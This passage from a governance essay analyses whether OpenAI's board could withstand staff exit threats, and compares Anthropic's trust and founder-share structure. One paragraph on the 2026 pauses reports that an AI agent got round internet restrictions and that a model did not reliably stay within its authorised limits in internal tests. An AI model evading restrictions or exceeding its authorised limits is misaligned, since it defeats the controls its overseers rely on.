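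The campaign had several features that the safety resignations lacked. Staff made a single demand, which Brockman could meet by doing nothing, and they made it before leaving, when OpenAI could still keep them. Their colleagues had nothing to lose, since the money was Brockman's and a smaller political fight might even help the company. The campaign did not need 97% of the staff, a leader or an offer from Microsoft.

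They got only part of what they wanted, because Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and has other rich donors. According to the Center for Political Accountability (2026), it had raised nearly $76 million by the summer, about a hundred times as much as Guardrails, to which some OpenAI researchers gave $5,000 each. Transformer also reported that an official of a sister organisation described OpenAI as one of its funders, although both OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company gave any money.

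Obsolete suspects that the blog post served mainly to keep employees from feeling responsible for the super PAC. Calming them this way would be easier than changing OpenAI's politics. Even so, a company would only do this if it cared what its researchers think.

OpenAI's change of position on Illinois law was a larger concession, because the company itself had to accept a stricter rule. Employees had said they were disappointed that it supported a bill to shield AI companies from liability. Transformer reports that within weeks OpenAI had withdrawn its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. Lehane was also promoting state laws as a model for federal ones, so the new position suited his wider strategy. It is hard to tell how much the staff influenced the change.

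### "Pacing the Frontier"

In 2026, according to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to slow AI development. OpenAI endorsed it. The signatories were about 9% of the staff, and half as many people as the whole company had in November 2023. Wang put the total across all labs at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of everyone working at a leading lab.

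No earlier public request for slower progress had drawn so many current employees. The form of the request made it easier to sign, because OpenAI would keep its position relative to other labs if the government slowed them all. If OpenAI slowed down alone, its staff would lose money as customers and colleagues moved to rivals. In the earlier example, an employee with $10 million in equity loses $500,000 when her company alone halts a release. She might lose only $100,000 if all its rivals had to stop too.

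The endorsement is weak evidence that staff can make OpenAI do something expensive, because the company agreed to a request addressed to someone else and didn't have to change anything until the government acted. The signatories didn't say they would leave if OpenAI refused, or if it agreed and then carried on as before. A company that might prefer a slower race but fears losing one could sincerely support such a petition.

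The petition showed signatories how many colleagues shared their view. That information could be useful if OpenAI later made a decision they strongly opposed, as the list of names was in 2023.

### Whether a rival employer gives complaints more weight

In 2023, the staff's letter threatening to quit was fully believable only because Microsoft had promised to hire them. By 2026, a dissatisfied researcher could go to Anthropic, which had similar resources and, from November, publicly traded shares. If Anthropic's offer covered her unvested equity and the cost of moving, she would be willing to leave even if none of her colleagues did, and a sensible manager would listen to her complaint before she wrote a letter.

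This probably explains part of what happened over the super PAC. Staff mentioned Anthropic, and OpenAI had good reason to take the warning seriously after losing Leike and Schulman to Anthropic. Obsolete suggests that OpenAI was open about the Hugging Face break-in because hiding it would have turned the company's researchers against it. That is plausible, but it is the journalist's inference, and OpenAI had another reason to be open, since Hugging Face could have disclosed the break-in itself.

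The evidence so far suggests only that complaints from people with good offers elsewhere can win concessions that are easy for the company to make, and can win them faster than resignations have. On harder questions, such as how much outsiders may see, OpenAI has made partial concessions while other parties were also pressing it. It tied its November programme to an agreement with the White House, and California had just sued the company over safety.

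Anthropic also weakens complaints at OpenAI over time, because it gives critics somewhere else to work. An offer from Anthropic gives a researcher influence at OpenAI only until she accepts it. If OpenAI ignores her and she leaves, the company has one fewer internal critic, after steady departures had already reduced their number. Managers who understood this might make small concessions to the people they most want to keep and let the others go.

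Staff at Anthropic are worried as well. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen sources, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that some insiders argued new training should stop. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. The sources chose to speak anonymously and stay, which spares them what they would lose by leaving but also hides from each of them how many colleagues agree. If staff lost faith in both companies, they could not credibly threaten to leave one for the other.

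### Staff on the side of a board

An exit threat could in principle help a board against its chief executive. Suppose the directors halt a release, the executives threaten to leave, and some of the safety researchers announce that they will leave if the directors back down. Giving way then has a cost too. Let r be the probability that this second group leaves after a retreat, and L′ the loss if it does. In the simplest version of the earlier model, the board now holds out if

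B + r·L′ > p·L(q)

Suppose B is 10, p is 80% and L(q) is 15. The right side is then 12, which is more than B, so a board without allies gives way. If the researchers have a 50% chance of leaving when the board retreats, and their departure would mean a loss of 6, the left side rises to 13 and the board holds out. The researchers can be a much smaller group than the one opposing the board, as long as they are hard to replace.

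No known case at OpenAI fits this description. In 2023, Murati and Sutskever supplied most of the directors' evidence, then signed the letter against them. Former employees filed the 2025 brief to defend the nonprofit's control, but they had already left, and the nonprofit's own board supported the plan they opposed. Staff pressed management over the super PAC without involving the directors.

The October letter came closest. The three people who wrote it addressed the board's safety committee about management's conduct, and Balesni says he had coordinated his work with board members as well as executives. But all three had already lost their jobs, so they could not threaten to quit. OpenAI's research leaders gave the public response, and the committee has not announced any action of its own.

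Researchers might be slow to help a board in this way even if they agreed with it. They would have to announce their intention while the directors were still deciding, but the directors in 2023 told almost nobody in advance. They would also have to trust the directors to hold out, since they could expect little protection if they publicly opposed the chief executive and he won. The 394 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" are the obvious candidates to do this, but so far they have only asked the government to act.

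## Whether a board could hold out today

By December 2026 OpenAI's directors had several advantages over the board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. The company had about two years of cash, no share sale was pending, and 394 employees had publicly asked for slower AI development. But more rivals could use the staff's skills than in 2023, Microsoft still had a licence to OpenAI's models, and the latest funding round was unfinished. The effect of these changes depends on what the directors want to do, because dismissing a chief executive would threaten different people than halting a release would.

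### Dismissing the chief executive

Dismissing Altman may now require the votes of six of the eight Group directors who are not employees. If exactly six voted to dismiss him, the two who opposed it would remain on the board. Those two could rehire him if three of the six changed sides, assuming that an ordinary majority of the eight can hire a chief executive. The Foundation could replace the two opponents before the vote, but that would warn Altman.

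Greg Brockman resigned within hours of Sam Altman's firing in 2023. He might well do so again, and would probably be a bigger loss now. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that in August 2026 he phoned Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending.

The rest of the staff would probably be less united than in 2023. The New Yorker interviewed more than a hundred people connected with OpenAI, and some said Altman had lost his staff's trust, according to a Polish summary, Spider's Web's *Pracownicy jadą po szefie OpenAI. "Atmosfera puczu w firmie* (2026). *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven current employees gave more than $215,000 to a group opposing the political network that Brockman backs. Neither report shows what most of the 4,500 employees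 think. Employees who criticize Altman may also still want him to stay, as Mira Murati wanted him back in 2023 despite her own complaints about him.

Microsoft's 2023 "blanket job guarantee" (Fortune, 2023) would have cost about $25 billion for 770 people. At the same price per person, hiring 4,500 would cost about $146 billion, more than all the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June 2026. It is hard to imagine any employer offering that. But hiring a key group of 150, the hypothetical figure used earlier, would cost about $4.9 billion, and several companies could afford that.

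Those people would also have more good places to go. OpenAI used to have a reputation for being years ahead, but its rivals have caught up, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*. If Altman founded a company, he would need chips and some way to replace OpenAI's models. In November 2023 he told Murati that if they could not get OpenAI back, "we have a new thing and the compute and the ip", according to messages published by Internal Tech Emails. Microsoft could still provide both. Another backer could supply chips, but his researchers would have to build new models.

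Altman has no equity to forfeit, but most of his staff have a lot. An employee with $5 million unvested at the March 2026 price would have about $7.2 million at the November price, ignoring any vesting in between. If she had the same outside offer as before, worth $3.5 million after moving costs, her tipping share would be 51%. If Altman's dismissal cut the share price by 30%, her tipping share would fall to 31%, almost the same as in the original example. The rise in OpenAI's value therefore protects the board only if investors don't respond to the dismissal by sharply lowering the share price.

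Investors could immediately withhold the roughly $9 billion still missing from the funding round, and Amazon's $35 billion would become less certain if the dismissal delayed a listing. OpenAI could manage without either sum for well over a year. Its largest computing suppliers would hurt themselves by cutting it off, so they would probably lobby the directors instead.

The staff could act much faster. The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* puts the first report of Microsoft's hiring of Altman at 12:17 a.m. California time on 20 November 2023, and the first report of the employees' letter six and a half hours later. Directors who started looking for a successor or checking their evidence after the announcement would again be too late. A board as unprepared as the one in 2023 would probably lose again, perhaps two times in three, though it might take weeks instead of days. This estimate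 is a judgement and depends mostly on whether the key researchers would follow Altman.

### Halting a major release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Stokel-Walker explains that an internal group recommends safeguards under it, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's safety committee can overrule that decision, but it would know less about the model than the managers who wanted to release it. The outside assessors who started work in November could help if the committee can question them directly.

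Management might also dispute the committee's authority. The company's charter gives the Foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions" but does not define the term, as Bracy and her co-author Orson Aguilar point out. Executives could say that they had already dealt with the safety problem and that the remaining question was commercial.

Ordinary employees would have less reason to leave over a halted release than over a dismissal. In the earlier example, a halt reduced the value of an employee's equity from $10 million to $9.5 million. If half of that equity were unvested, she would forfeit $4.75 million by resigning in protest. A rival might cover that loss to hire a leading researcher, but probably not for hundreds of sales and product staff. Many researchers would also support the halt, especially after the summer's security incidents.

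A halt would drain OpenAI's cash slowly, and the company could afford the $10.5 billion that a six-month halt cost in the earlier example. Investors might object before cash ran short if the halt delayed a listing. A halt would achieve much less if Microsoft's licence lets it offer the halted model to its own customers, so the directors would need to check that too.

A walkout would undermine a board's decision to halt a model less than its decision to dismiss a chief executive. A dismissed chief executive can keep leading the same staff at a rival, but if some staff leave over a halted model, OpenAI still owns the model and it remains unreleased, at least until those who left or a competitor build something similar.

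Suppose a halt is worth only 5 to the board, on the earlier scale where a dismissal was worth 10, but is still worth 4 after a walkout. If only a few executives and their teams are likely to leave, and their departure would be a loss of 3, the board can hold out even if it is certain they will go.

The chief executive can change that calculation by threatening to resign unless the committee backs down. The staff would then have to decide whether to follow him, as they would after a dismissal. If the possible loss rises to 10, the board can hold out only if the chance of a walkout is below 45%. A committee that intends to halt a release should therefore know who would run the company if he resigned over it.

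### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI stopped much of its own work that summer and autumn. According to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026), in August it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that, after an AI agent got round internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused the remaining training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

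These decisions are evidence of how much a halt would hurt OpenAI. Its revenue reached a record $10 billion in the third quarter, and investors still put in new money at a higher valuation than in March. If any staff or investors threatened to leave over the pauses, the threats did not prevent the pauses. But the third quarter ended before the shelved model was due, so the revenue OpenAI lost by not releasing it would appear only later.

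The pauses are weak evidence about an exit threat, because management chose to make them. Altman and his executives could explain the pauses to the staff and decide when to resume work. Nobody had to choose between the directors and the chief executive. If the safety committee had ordered the same pauses while Altman told employees that the pauses were unnecessary and would cost them money, more people might have threatened to leave.

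But the same executives have shelved a model themselves, so they would find it harder to argue that OpenAI could not survive a similar delay ordered by the board. The committee could cite the pauses as a precedent, particularly if it set the same test for resuming work.

### What the directors could prepare

The directors in 2023 had the votes to dismiss Sam Altman but little else they needed. Most of what they lacked would have taken weeks to arrange, and much of it would also help a board that halted a release.

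| Measure | Main effect on the board's position | What the board had in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons ready to publish | Lower p; higher B, because retreating after a serious public charge is harder | A 52-page memo of largely unchecked claims, and one vague phrase in public |
| A successor agreed beforehand | Lower p and L(q) | Murati, who was soon working for Altman's return; then Emmett Shear, found in two days |
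| Support from senior researchers | Lower p and L(q); the decision keeps more of its value after a walkout | Ilya Sutskever, who changed sides after three days |
| Retention grants | Lower p, by raising the tipping share | No announced grants, and a share sale that the buyers could cancel |
| Cash reserves | Lower L(q), because the company can wait for new investors | Only a fraction of Microsoft's promised $10 billion |
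| Staged decisions | Lower p, with less for staff to rally against at once | Altman's dismissal and Brockman's removal from the board on the same day |
| Outside counsel | Lower p, if staff trust the findings more than the directors | An outside investigation only after Altman's return |

Support from senior researchers would probably help most. In the dismissal example, suppose a successor kept enough of the company working that a walkout caused a loss of 5 instead of 10. The board could then hold out as long as the chance of a walkout was below 77%, up from 56%. If the leading researchers also stayed, those who left would struggle to rebuild the lab elsewhere, and the decision might still be worth 6 after a walkout instead of 2. The board could then hold out even if everyone else was certain to leave.

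Retention grants work better in cash than in shares, because cash keeps its value if colleagues leave. In the original example, an extra $2 million in unvested shares raised the employee's tipping share from 30% to 50%. A promise of $2 million in cash for staying a year would raise it to 70%, as long as she expects OpenAI to be able to pay. Promising the same to all 4,500 employees would cost $9 billion, and OpenAI would run out of money less than two months sooner.

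The same $2 million would do little to keep someone with a $30 million offer from Meta or Anthropic, so the directors would need much larger grants for the key group. Paying 150 people $20 million each would cost another $3 billion. Employees who objected on principle might see the payments as a bribe. Some might take the money and leave after a year, but by then the board would have had time to hire and train replacements.

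Outside lawyers could check the evidence before the directors acted, but lawyers often advise a client to say as little as possible. The directors should therefore commission a summary they can publish, and decide in advance how to protect the people who supplied the evidence.

Acting in stages works particularly well for halting a release. The committee could delay a model for 30 days, publish the test the model has to pass and allow limited access in the meantime. For a dismissal, the board could first announce an investigation and put the chief executive on paid leave. That would give employees less reason to resign at once, but it would give him weeks to organise a campaign and find them a new employer.

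To discourage a walkout, the directors would also need to decide what they would accept before they started negotiating, and then keep to it. During the 2023 negotiations, Altman asked Murati why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". If he was right, the directors had encouraged him and his supporters to think that more pressure would work.

Most of these preparations are hard to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows about a planned dismissal has a 3% chance of revealing it. The chance of a leak is then 11% if four people know and 37% if 15 do, including the lawyers, the successor and a few researchers. The board could reduce the risk by bringing in the lawyers first and the researchers only on the last day, but then the researchers would have little time to decide. Halting a release needs less secrecy, because the committee is supposed to ask questions about models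 before release.

The board would probably have a better than even chance of making a dismissal last if it had checked the evidence and had a credible successor in place and several leading researchers on its side. Cash and retention grants could not replace any of these three conditions.

### The attorneys general as a counterweight

The conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached to the recapitalization bind OpenAI whoever runs it, so nobody can remove them by resigning. If the staff forced out every director, the new board would inherit the same safety committee and the same limits on giving up control.

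This most affects what the directors can offer in a settlement. On the Sunday night of the 2023 crisis, Altman texted Murati, "what if msft acquires openai?", and suggested that an acquisition might provide the governance the board wanted. Today the Foundation would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. That is more than four times as long as the whole crisis lasted, and enough time for the employees' anger to fade or for a regulator to go to court.

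The directors could also refuse more convincingly. Thomas Schelling argued that a threat is more credible when the person making it cannot back down, and the same applies to resisting one. Group directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety matters, so an investor who offers money for the release of a halted model is asking them to break a legal commitment and has less reason to expect them to agree.

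Directors who want to give way could still say, as OpenAI's executives did in 2023, that the mission requires a functioning company. A regulator would struggle to show that these directors were motivated by money unless they had said so in writing. The conditions also do not prevent a board from reinstating a chief executive, so they would have done little to stop the central concession of the 2023 settlement.

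Enforcement is also slow. Bracy and Aguilar, who campaign for stricter oversight of OpenAI, say that California's attorney general confirmed an ongoing investigation in reply to their public records request. An investigation can take months and a lawsuit years. A court can act faster in an emergency, for example by ordering OpenAI not to sign away the Foundation's rights while a case is pending.

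However, a court is unlikely to order researchers back to work, because American courts do not generally force people to perform personal services. The attorneys general could preserve the board's authority over OpenAI even if nobody was left to run the company. They would help more if the committee had halted a release, because executives would still need its permission to release the model even if OpenAI lost half its staff.

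### Anthropic's answer to the same problem

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, three years after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, appoints and removes four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which include the election of the other three directors.

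The founders cast those votes through a single special share. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the share's weight adjusts whenever the company issues stock, so new investors cannot dilute it, and that a majority of the seven normally decides how to vote it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore cannot use it alone. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss him directly. However, its four directors are a majority of the board and presumably could.

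This structure protects Anthropic well against shareholders who threaten to outvote the people in charge. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the structure could make an unwanted merger, a tender offer or the removal of directors by a shareholder vote more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. OpenAI's Class N share gives the Foundation similar protection, but a hostile vote was not the threat OpenAI's directors faced in 2023.

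If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, the other founders would be the obvious leaders of a walkout. They include the heads of computing, science and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model). All seven founders left OpenAI together in 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so employees would have good reason to believe them if they threatened to leave together again.

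The founders' equity would do little to stop them from leaving. Each owned roughly 240 million shares before the listing, including about 2.8 million in options and restricted stock units (promises of future shares), according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A founder who lost all of those 2.8 million by leaving would give up only about 1% of the holding. The remaining shares would lose value if the company suffered, which gives the founders, but also the trust's directors, a reason to settle.

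Founders who resigned might not lose their voting power immediately. The special share starts to lapse when fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, and the company buys it back for nothing after a further 450 days, about 18 months in all. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), relaying a report from before the filing, tied the founders' control to keeping a minimum number of shares. If that is the only test of eligibility, founders who resigned could keep voting for three of the directors.

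*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that a special class of stock also lets Anthropic's employees vote on certain matters, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and that together with the founders they can overrule the trust. This resembles Hart and Moore's proposal that a key group should control the assets it makes valuable. Employees who can win a vote have less need to threaten to resign, but the trust is then less able to hold out against them.

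Investors and suppliers would be a smaller problem for the trust's directors than the founders would be. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and has since raised more from its listing, so investors would struggle to force a quick decision by refusing new money. Its supply of computing power is less secure. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company depends on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and that the big cloud providers also compete with it. Those providers could offer jobs and chips to anyone who left.

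Anthropic's prospectus covers the danger in general terms. It lists failure to keep key staff among the company's risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also includes a warning that senior departures could weaken the culture behind the company's success, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*.

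Anthropic's design makes an exit threat less likely mainly by giving the people who could make one a large say in running the company. As long as the trust and the founders agree, nobody has much reason to threaten to leave. If they disagreed about whether Amodei should keep his job or how to handle a dangerous model, the trust's four directors would have the votes to act. But they would face a more united group of leaders than OpenAI's board did in 2023, and richer employers would be bidding for those leaders.
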